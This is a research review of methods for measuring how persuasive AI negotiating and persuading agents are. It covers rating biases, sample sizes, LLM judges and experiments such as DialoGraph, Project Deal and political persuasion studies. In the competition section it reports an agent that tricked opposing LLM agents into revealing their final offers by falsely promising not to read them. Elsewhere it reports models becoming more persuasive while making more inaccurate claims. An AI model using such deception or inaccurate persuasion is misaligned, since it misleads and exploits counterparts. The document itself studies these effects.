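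Researchers can add their own questions about tactics. Participants in *KODIS* (2025), a collection of dispute-resolution dialogues, answered an eight-question version of the inventory. They also said how much they agreed with statements about both sides' behaviour, such as "The OTHER PARTY expressed frustration."

### How ratings go wrong

A buyer who likes the seller may give it high marks for everything, including things they barely noticed. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it makes answers to different questions rise and fall together. In Curhan and colleagues' data, feelings about the process and feelings about the relationship had a correlation of 0.83. Correcting for noise in the measures, using the reliabilities they report, raises this to about 0.96, which means people hardly distinguished between the two.

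That might reflect real experience, since people tend to trust someone who listens. Curhan and colleagues also note that points won were related to feelings about the deal but not clearly to the other three groups, so the answers reflect more than general satisfaction with the result. A general liking for the counterpart could still have influenced all of the answers.

A researcher can test whether a seller's friendliness affects buyers' other ratings by including a question whose answer should not depend on it. If two sellers give the same description of a television, buyers should rate the description as equally accurate. If they rate the friendlier seller's description as more accurate, the friendliness has affected their ratings.

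Missing ratings can inflate an agent's average, because people who walk away annoyed often don't fill in the questionnaire. Suppose 100 people talk to each of two agents. Sixty rate the first agent, averaging 4.0, and 90 rate the second, averaging 3.6. If everyone who left would have given a 2, the full averages would be 3.2 and 3.44, putting the second agent ahead.

Some researchers analyse ratings only from people who reached a deal. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports that, among the 319 participants who reached an agreement and reported their satisfaction, the treatment group was more satisfied with its agreements than the control group by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Like the average price of completed deals, this comparison could mislead if the treatment affected who reached an agreement. The instructions for the Subjective Value Inventory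 sensibly tell people to answer what they can even if they made no deal.

Judges also disagree about persuasiveness. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.188 for crowdsourced choices between 22 debate participants. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who chose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed with each other 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

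An average rating can be useful even when individual judges agree little. The overall rankings of the 22 debaters were stable, because judges' individual quirks cancel out. If we treat an alpha of 0.188 as the correlation between two judges, the average of 20 judges has a reliability of about 0.82. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer messages.

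### How many judges a study needs

Suppose ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. With 20 judges, the standard error of an agent's average rating is 1/√20, or about 0.22 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 0.44 points, so an agent that scores 3.5 could have a true average as low as 3.1 or as high as 3.9. The margin for the difference between two agents with 20 judges each is about 0.62 points.

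Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the formula is:

judges per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

Detecting a difference of 0.5 points takes about 63 judges per agent, and a difference of 0.2 points takes about 390. A difference of 0.08 points, such as 3.50 against 3.58, takes about 2,450 judges per agent, or 4,900 in all.

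The assumed standard deviation is realistic but slightly low. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* reports standard deviations of 1.54 and 1.81 for satisfaction with the process on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 1.0 and 1.2 on a five-point scale. With a standard deviation of 1.2, detecting the 0.08-point difference would take about 3,500 judges per agent.

A study may need fewer people if each person rates both agents. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,225 people would be enough to detect the 0.08-point difference. The researcher should vary which agent comes first, because people may grow tired or compare the second agent with the first.

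Collecting many judgments from a few people gives much less information than collecting the same number from many people. Parvaneh and colleagues' 400 comparisons came from 20 people. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, those 400 comparisons carry about as much information as 83 independent ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that each agent needed to complete at least 100 negotiations with people for a reliable ranking. By March 2024, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, fewer than ten per agent.

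### Language models as judges

These numbers are a reason to consider replacing people with an LLM judge, a large language model that reads the transcript and rates how persuasive the agent was. It can rate thousands of negotiations cheaply. Researchers who have compared these judges with people report very different levels of agreement, partly because they compare different things.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the model agreed with the majority of human judges on 72% of pairs. On average, 65% of the people judging a pair sided with its majority, so the model matched the majority somewhat more often than a typical person did. Agreement between individual people was lower, at 56%, because a single person is harder to match than a majority, which averages out individual quirks.

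*MA²P* (2026) reports moderate agreement between GPT-4o-mini and two master's students in computer science on whether persuasive dialogues were better than, comparable to or worse than an alternative. The weighted kappa was 0.549, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The students judged separate sets of dialogues, so their agreement with each other can't be measured for comparison.

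It also matters who the human judges are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The LLM's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each group's average was reliable, so carelessness among the crowdworkers does not by itself explain the low correlations. Ratings of summaries may behave differently from ratings of persuasion, but an LLM judge that agrees with two computer science students may not agree with people shopping for a television.

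Language models do worse at predicting whether an argument will change a particular person's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models, each playing the person who wrote the post, judged the replies one at a time. The best, GPT-5.5, was right 59% of the time (kappa 0.178), and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 54% (kappa 0.079). Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because half the replies were successful.

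Some of the errors may come from the data, since a reply can count as unsuccessful when the person who wrote the post never read it. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people, which suggests that they share a bias, so a panel of several models would not remove the error. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did and more to signs of credibility. They also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more often persuaded by new material. All eight models became less likely to predict a change of mind when Chen and colleagues asked them to judge as outside observers, which is the role an LLM judge usually has.

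*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its LLM judge generally gave higher scores to replies that had changed someone's view than to replies that had not. The choice of unsuccessful replies may partly explain why this result differs from that of Chen and colleagues. They took their unsuccessful replies from the same discussions as the successful ones, so a model could not do well just by recognizing which opinions are easier to change.

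A judge that is unreliable on single conversations may still rank agents fairly well. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and LLM ratings of traits such as deference and guardedness. For single samples of behaviour, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, and agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models. Vaccaro and colleagues had both people and AI negotiators complete the Subjective Value Inventory, and their scores correlated at 0.54. The AI scores are therefore informative, but they account for only about 29% of the variation in the human ones.

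The LLM judge should also see the same material as the people it replaces. Oh and colleagues' example survey contains the buyer and seller's conversation and a summary of the deal. Their example prompt for an LLM judge also includes the seller's private reasoning, such as its willingness to take anything above $400. A judge with that information can tell how good the deal was in a way no buyer could.

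*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) suggests running many negotiations between AI agents and a smaller number with people, then using the smaller set to correct the results of the larger one. The same approach could work for ratings. An LLM judge could score every transcript, while the buyers in a random sample of the negotiations give their own ratings. The researcher would then adjust each agent's LLM score by the average gap between the buyers' ratings and the judge's scores in that agent's sampled negotiations. Each agent needs its own correction because a judge that undervalues emotional appeals will underrate the agents that rely on them most.

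## Checking whether the ratings agree with the sale price

If buyers reliably rated agents that sold at higher prices as more persuasive, researchers could use whichever measure was easier to collect. Checking this requires ratings and prices from the same negotiations. *DIALOGRAPH* (Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) reports both for five seller bots, and the two measures mostly agree, but five averages are weak evidence. In two larger experiments with language models, ratings changed little even when prices differed considerably.

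### Five seller bots and 90 dialogues

Joshi and colleagues tested whether a seller bot does better when it tracks the tactics used so far in the conversation. They trained five small neural-network bots on the CraigslistBargain dialogues. They used rules to label each message with tactics from a list of 21, including proposing a price, hedging ("I could come down a bit"), mentioning family and making a side offer.

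All five bots used the same components to read the buyer's messages and write replies, and differed only in how they handled the history of tactics. The simplest, HED, ignored it. FeHED, the best earlier system, summarized it with a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as the conversation goes on. HED+RNN and HED+Transformer used two standard kinds of neural network for sequences. DialoGraph linked each tactic to the ones that came later and learned how much weight to give each link.

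Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then played the buyer. Each worker talked to only one bot, because people tend to get better at such conversations with practice. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how persuasive, coherent (on topic) and natural (humanlike) the bot was, and how well it understood what they typed. The researchers discarded incomplete conversations and those in which nobody was trying to negotiate, which left 90 dialogues, or about 18 per bot. They then read these to find the agreed price.

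| Bot | Persuasive | Coherent | Natural | Sale price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HED | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.50 | −2.13 |
| FeHED | 3.30 | 3.75 | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| HED+RNN | 2.81 | 3.27 | 3.36 | −3.68 |
| HED+Transformer | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.70 | −0.07 |
| DialoGraph | 3.58 | 3.94 | 3.75 | 0.49 |

DialoGraph ranked first for persuasiveness, coherence and price. Joshi and colleagues noticed that HED and FeHED tended to accept the buyer's proposal, whereas DialoGraph and HED+Transformer made counteroffers. The very low ratios for HED and HED+RNN must come partly from items whose target was close to the listing price, since even giving away the $275 television would lower the ratio only to −2.31.

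### How closely the averages match

The correlation between persuasiveness and the sale price ratio, calculated from Joshi and colleagues' table, is 0.83 across the five bots. With so few bots, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 8% of the time even if the two were unrelated (p ≈ 0.08). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be almost perfect or absent. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the bots, is 0.80, with an exact p-value of 0.13.

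Most of the agreement comes from the contrast between two bots that sold very badly, HED and HED+RNN, and three that sold reasonably well. Without the first two, the correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.20. Three bots are too few to estimate a correlation, so this doesn't show that the ratings are useless for comparing competent sellers. It does show that the 0.83 is almost no evidence about how well the ratings make that comparison. Developers usually need to compare competent sellers, since they don't need a survey to identify a bot that sells goods for far less than buyers would pay.

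The ratings and prices put two of the ten possible pairs of bots in opposite orders. Buyers rated HED+Transformer more persuasive than FeHED (3.50 against 3.30), but HED+Transformer got lower prices. If each bot sold the television at its average price ratio, HED+Transformer would get about $186 and FeHED about $213. HED+RNN also had a higher persuasiveness rating than HED but a lower price ratio.

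Chance could easily explain either reversal. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the difference between two bots' average ratings, with 18 buyers each, is about 0.65 points. Only HED and HED+RNN trail the top-rated bots by more than that. DialoGraph's 0.08-point lead over HED+Transformer is far too small to confirm in this study.

It is also odd that all four of HED's average ratings, including the 2.50 for understanding the buyer, end in exactly .50. With about 20 buyers, an average should fall on a whole or half point only about one time in ten. HED's averages may therefore come from far fewer buyers, or someone may have rounded them. Either possibility is a reason to trust HED's ratings less, which matters because HED is one of the two bots that produce most of the correlation.

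### A better bot may do better at everything

Persuasiveness ratings correlate more closely with coherence ratings (0.91) than with price. That could be a halo effect, but coherence could also make an agent more persuasive, since an argument is unlikely to persuade anyone if it has nothing to do with what they just said.

An automatic measure, which a halo effect cannot influence, correlates even more strongly with the ratings. Before testing the bots with buyers, Joshi and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how closely each bot's sentences matched the meaning of what human sellers had written at the same points in the original dialogues. BERTScore correlates at 0.98 with the buyers' persuasiveness ratings and at 0.91 with the sale price ratio. Even the average number of words per message correlates with price at 0.86, slightly more strongly than the persuasiveness ratings do.

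These correlations also come from only five bots, so their exact order means little. But they suggest a simple reason why the ratings agreed with the price. The better-built bots wrote more sensible sentences, seemed more persuasive and were less likely to accept terrible offers. The buyers' ratings may therefore have reflected a bot's general quality rather than the effect of its arguments on the price.

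Bots that sounded more natural did not tend to get better prices. HED had the highest naturalness rating, 4.50, and the second-worst price. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this was because it gave short, generic replies such as "Yes it is", which sounded natural but didn't help it bargain. Across the five bots, naturalness correlates at 0.03 with price and −0.48 with persuasiveness.

### Why agreement between bots says little about single conversations

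Suppose bot A sells the television to three buyers for $220, $210 and $200, and they rate its persuasiveness 2, 3 and 4. Bot B sells it to three others for $250, $240 and $230, and they rate the bot 3, 4 and 5. Bot B has the higher average rating and the higher average price, so it is better by both measures. But for each bot, the buyers who paid more gave lower ratings.

A developer who uses ratings to train a bot needs to know how ratings and prices relate within that bot's conversations. Rewarding bot A for its most highly rated conversations, for example, would teach it to sell for $200 instead of $220. Joshi and colleagues report only averages for whole bots, which can't show this relationship.

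Analyzing the 90 dialogues individually could reveal more than comparing the five bots' averages. With only five averages, a correlation must be at least 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To remove differences in quality between the bots, a researcher could subtract each bot's average rating and average price from the figures for its individual conversations, then correlate what remains. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 conversations, and detecting one of 0.2 takes about 194. The study was therefore large enough to find a moderate relationship between rating and price in single conversations, but not a weak one.

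The price in a single conversation also depends heavily on the buyer. Joshi and colleagues print three dialogues in which DialoGraph sells a $40 tire kit to a buyer with a target of $36. The bot asked for $38.80 in all three. One buyer, who had started at $25, kept refusing and got the kit for $36, a ratio of 0. Another said that $36 was the most they could pay, but then accepted $38.80, a ratio of 0.70. That conversation had the highest price of the three, but it was probably the least coherent, since the bot opened it by mentioning the buyer's interest in "my apartment".

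In the remaining dialogue, the buyer insisted on $36 and the bot replied, "I can do that," but then entered a formal offer of $37.20. The ratio is 0 using the price the bot agreed to in words and 0.30 using the formal offer. Because the target and the listing price are only $4 apart, a decision about how to read a transcript can noticeably change the score.

### What the buyer knows when rating

The workers filled in the survey after the negotiation, so the price may have shaped their ratings. A buyer who offers $25 for the tire kit and hears "yes" has no reason to call the seller persuasive, but a buyer who pays more than planned may assume the seller was persuasive. The persuasiveness ratings could therefore correlate strongly with price without adding any information beyond it.

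Knowing the price can also pull ratings the other way. A buyer who regrets paying $38.80 may give the bot low marks out of annoyance. The two effects could offset each other, so a correlation of zero wouldn't prove that buyers had ignored the price.

A researcher could measure the effect by giving each reader one of two transcripts that are identical except for the last two messages. In one version the television buyer pays $240, and in the other the seller gives in and accepts $200. If readers of the $240 version rate the seller's earlier arguments as more persuasive, the difference comes from the ending. The result would apply most directly to readers, since a buyer who has spent ten minutes haggling may care more about the price.

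### Ratings and prices in Project Deal

Project Deal, the employee marketplace that Anthropic ran with Claude models, also produced prices and people's opinions of the deals. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how their agent should bargain. The agents then traded in four parallel markets on Slack. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of the markets. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5.

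Each employee had $100 to spend. They exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Before learning which market was real, the employees saw the results of all four and answered a survey. Sixty-one people started it and 52 finished.

The table compares having Opus with having Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

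| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| Fairness of deals, 1 to 7 | 4.05 against 4.06 | Not given |
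| Preferred set of deals | 17 people against 11 | 0.345 |

The price estimates use all 782 deals from the four markets and compare sales of the same item. This removes differences between items, but not differences in whom the agents chose to deal with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its advantage came from the search rather than the bargaining. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. The difference in asking prices could explain much of the $30 gap without any difference in persuasion.

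Anthropic describes the inequality as "imperceptible to the participants", but the survey supports a weaker conclusion. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 61% preferred their Opus results, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 76%. The satisfaction estimate is similarly uncertain. Its p-value implies an interval from about −0.3 to 0.7 points, which includes both no effect and a difference most researchers would consider worth having.

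The nearly identical fairness ratings may also hide a difference. On Anthropic's scale, 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 meant unfair to the other. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, Opus's good sales and good purchases would move the average in opposite directions, and could cancel out even if people had noticed both. This would not happen if the ends stood for the employee and the other party. Separate averages for sales and purchases would show whether the ratings had cancelled out.

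The amounts were also small. In the real market, the average employee made about 5.4 deals, roughly half as a buyer and half as a seller. Over that many deals, the estimated price disadvantage from having Haiku would be about $14. A person could reasonably notice that loss and still call every deal fair.

Participants in Project Deal rated how fair the deals were, not how persuasive the agents were, so the results can't show whether ratings of persuasiveness match prices. But Anthropic measured a clear price difference between two models, while its survey found no clear difference in how people felt about the deals.

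### Instructions to bargain hard

Some employees asked their agents to be aggressive. One wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Claude identified these employees from the interviews, and Anthropic compared their results with everyone else's.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid.

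This is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter. Buyers with aggressive agents paid an estimated $0.56 more (p = 0.778). That implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so the instructions could have helped buyers as much as having Opus did. The employees also chose their own instructions, and those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the others in what they owned and what they wanted to buy.

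### Warmth and dominance in a larger competition

Vaccaro and colleagues had far more data on how an agent's style affects both the price and the other side's opinion. People around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained with one another in 180,098 negotiations over a used table, a used chair, a job contract or a rental contract. The table and chair negotiations were only about price. The chair's seller could sell it to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120, so they had $80 to divide.

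Instructions made a large difference here. The least successful agent gained an average of $9.80 per chair negotiation over its alternative, and the most successful gained $49.13, counting failed negotiations as zero. The contrast with Project Deal may be partly due to stronger instructions. Many competitors wrote detailed strategies, and Vaccaro and colleagues told the model to forget everything it knew about negotiation and follow only the competitor's advice. The employees in Project Deal, by contrast, had one short interview.

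GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. The next table shows roughly how much an agent's average gain changes when its score rises by 50 points. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Change in instructions | Used table, all negotiations | Used table, deals only | Used chair, all negotiations | Used chair, deals only |
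|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points warmer | +$6.00 | −$6.00 | +$3.00 | −$1.00* |
| 50 points more dominant | −$1.00* | +$0.50* | +$3.00 | +$4.00 |

Warm agents reached more deals, which raised their average gain even when they got a worse price in each deal. For the used table, warmth appears to reduce an agent's gain if an evaluator counts only completed sales, but to increase it if the evaluator also counts failed negotiations. Dominance helped agents get a better price when buying or selling the chair but made no clear difference for the table.

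Vaccaro and Curhan note that earlier research seemed to conflict on this point. Jeong and colleagues found that communicating warmly was counterproductive when people bargained over price. Kopelman and colleagues found that displaying positive emotion made a deal more likely and won concessions. The results for the used table show how warmth can lead to both worse prices and more deals, but not why it would win concessions.

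According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), warm agents consistently outperformed cold ones. That fairly describes the averages across all negotiations, but the effects were small compared with the variation between negotiations. Warmth and dominance together explained about 0.2% of the variation in gains for both the table and the chair. Even effects this small are statistically clear with tens of thousands of negotiations.

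### What the other agent's rating measured

After each negotiation, the opposing agent filled in the Subjective Value Inventory. Warm agents received higher scores, which at first sight suggests that their counterparts enjoyed dealing with them.

The scores mostly reflected whether there was a deal. In the chair negotiations, 68% of which ended in a deal, the average score was 4.96. Agents that reached a deal gave an average of about 5.7, which implies an average of about 3.4 from those that did not. Among completed deals, the standard deviation was about 0.15 points for scores and about $29 for gains. Even if price had explained all the variation in those scores, a price $29 worse would have lowered an agent's score by only about 0.15 points on average.

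Warmth also had almost no effect on the scores in completed deals. For the chair, agents whose instructions were 50 points warmer scored about 0.25 points higher across all negotiations, but only about 0.01 points higher in completed deals. Warm agents seem to have earned their higher scores mainly by reaching a deal more often, so the scores add little information beyond the agreement rate.

People might be more sensitive to price than GPT-4o-mini was. To check how well AI scores match human ones, Vaccaro and colleagues gave an AI agent transcripts of negotiations involving people and asked it to fill in the inventory from each person's point of view. Its scores correlated at 0.576 with those of the 228 people. If people also gave much lower scores when talks failed, the AI's ability to recognize a failure could account for much of that agreement. The correlation among completed deals alone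 would better test whether the AI can tell how a person feels about a price.

Individual agents' results show why it helps to know how many of their negotiations failed. The agent Inject+Voss ranked second for the value it claimed but in the bottom 12% for its counterparts' scores. It asked counterparts to list their planned offers, including their best and final one, and falsely promised that it would not see the answer. In one negotiation over a chair, the buyer had opened at $100 but listed $120 as its final offer, which Inject+Voss accepted. When a counterpart did not reveal its offers, Inject+Voss kept asking "how am I supposed to do that?" and would accept only an offer that had stayed the same five times in a row.

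Vaccaro and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that counterparts found these negotiations deeply unsatisfactory. They may be right, but scores in completed deals were nearly always close to 5.7, so an average in the bottom 12% of agents probably means that many of that agent's negotiations failed. The counterparts may have been reacting to having no deal rather than to being tricked.

An agent can also fail by being too stubborn. An agent called The Art of the Deal, whose author told it to use ruthless tactics, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. In one negotiation it turned down $125 for the chair, $85 more than the store would have paid, and the buyer eventually walked away. MIT Sloan reports that other agents often walked away from it too, so it struggled to claim value.

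An agent can get good results and still be rated highly by its counterparts. NegoMate, the overall winner, prepared a detailed strategy before bargaining. It earned the most points in the job and rental negotiations and had the second-highest score from its counterparts. Those negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on issues they cared little about in exchange for ones they valued more. When only the price is at stake, any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

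The side that gets the worse deal may not object. Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, and its instructions were to build rapport and use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. In one negotiation it asked the buyer about its plans for the chair, praised the buyer's vision for the living room and sold it the chair for $126 with a small cushion. The buyer called this "a great compromise", although it had mentioned at the start that a local store was selling a similar chair for $120.

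## Testing whether the agent changes beliefs and actions

A buyer who praises the seller and pays $260 for the television might have done both after reading only the advertisement. Ratings and prices are therefore not enough to show what the agent's words changed. A researcher also needs to know what buyers would have thought and done without the conversation, and can estimate this by randomly assigning some people to talk to the agent and comparing them with people who don't.

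### How the experiment works

Suppose 200 people read the advertisement for the television and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the television is to work for another five years. The researcher randomly assigns half of them to chat with the seller agent and the other half to chat with the same language model about cooking. Everyone then answers the question again and chooses whether to buy the television with real money.

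Random assignment means the two groups differ only by chance at the start. The cooking chat, known as an active control, accounts for changes from talking to any chatbot or from answering a question twice. The real purchase matters because people can report an opinion without spending any money.

Suppose the average answer rises from 40 to 52 among people who met the seller and from 40 to 43 among people who talked about cooking. The persuasive effect is 52 − 43, or 9 points, rather than the 12 points that researchers would report without a control group. Researchers usually call these percentage points, although they measure a change in the average answer rather than in the percentage of people who did something. For actions, the effect is a difference in percentages of people. If 30% of those who met the seller and 24% of the control group buy the television, the effect is 6 percentage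 points, or six more sales per hundred people.

To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of people's answers:

effect in standard deviations = (average in the agent group − average in the control group) / standard deviation of the answers

If the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 9-point effect is 0.36 standard deviations. If they also follow a bell curve, the average person who met the seller would give a higher answer than about 64% of the control group. If the standard deviation were only 10 points, the same effect would be 0.90 standard deviations, so an agent can look more persuasive when it is tested on people whose answers vary less.

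Using people's answers from before the conversation reduces the number of participants the experiment needs. Without those answers, detecting a 9-point effect with 80% power takes about 121 people per group. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts this to about 44.

### Facts work better than personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used this design with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

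Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average. The researchers tried giving models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and training them on data that also included age, gender and political views. No method added more than 1 point.

Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, made a bigger difference. Models told to supply information and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values were less effective. When the researchers compared the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. They did not vary the number of claims while holding everything else constant, so other features of the arguments may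 explain some of this association.

Training also made the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, enough to match or beat the August 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points.

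The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from roughly two to more than nine.

This doesn't show that the inaccurate claims were what persuaded people. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that helped run the study, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

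### Debaters and canvassers

An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

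The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The researchers chose one group through a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and offered the best performers prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

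| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The debaters started using more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

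Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length worked better. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Speed and length changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, but it suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say rather than from choosing better arguments.

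The people being persuaded were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A questionnaire after a negotiation may therefore miss false claims.

In the final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, though in the experiment they had to do it by typing. The AI's effect was about three times as large as theirs, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference between the two effects is more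 certain.

Most of the persuasion wore off. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

A seller may improve the buyer's opinion of the television without getting the buyer to pay for it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, language models urged participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address on a separate website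 and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

In one experiment, the conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and people gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from their bonus. In the other experiment, it raised signing by 19.7 percentage points.

The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Among eight strategies, giving information about the issue was one of the best at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who had.

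Hackenburg and colleagues report no significant correlation between the effects on opinions and the effects on signing, either across 15 versions of the conversation (0.05) or across the eight strategies (0.18). But with so few data points, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.6 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The results for the information strategy are better evidence that opinions are a poor guide to actions, because they come from direct comparisons between large groups.

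A similar split could easily happen in a sale. A long list of the television's features might impress someone who had no plans to buy it, while a keen buyer might only need to hear that the seller can deliver on Saturday.

### Persuading people without understanding them

Good persuaders often seem to understand the other person. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others know and want "theory of mind". *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model needs this ability to persuade.

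In their game, a persuader has to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. The target begins with only some of the facts and prefers C. Learning two more facts would make the target prefer A, but learning all of them would make it prefer B. The persuader therefore has to reveal those two facts and withhold others. In one version the persuader can see what the target knows and wants, and in the other it has to ask.

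The researchers compared people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, as persuaders. The first target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and chose whatever best fitted its assigned values. The researchers then replaced the program with people, who either played the same role or acted on their own values. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

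| Target | o3, had to ask | People, had to ask | o3, could see | People, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than chance. When people took the program's place, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, although its leads of 17 and 6 points were not statistically significant. With people who had assigned values, it asked about their knowledge or wishes only 0.4 times per game and stated 4.4 facts.

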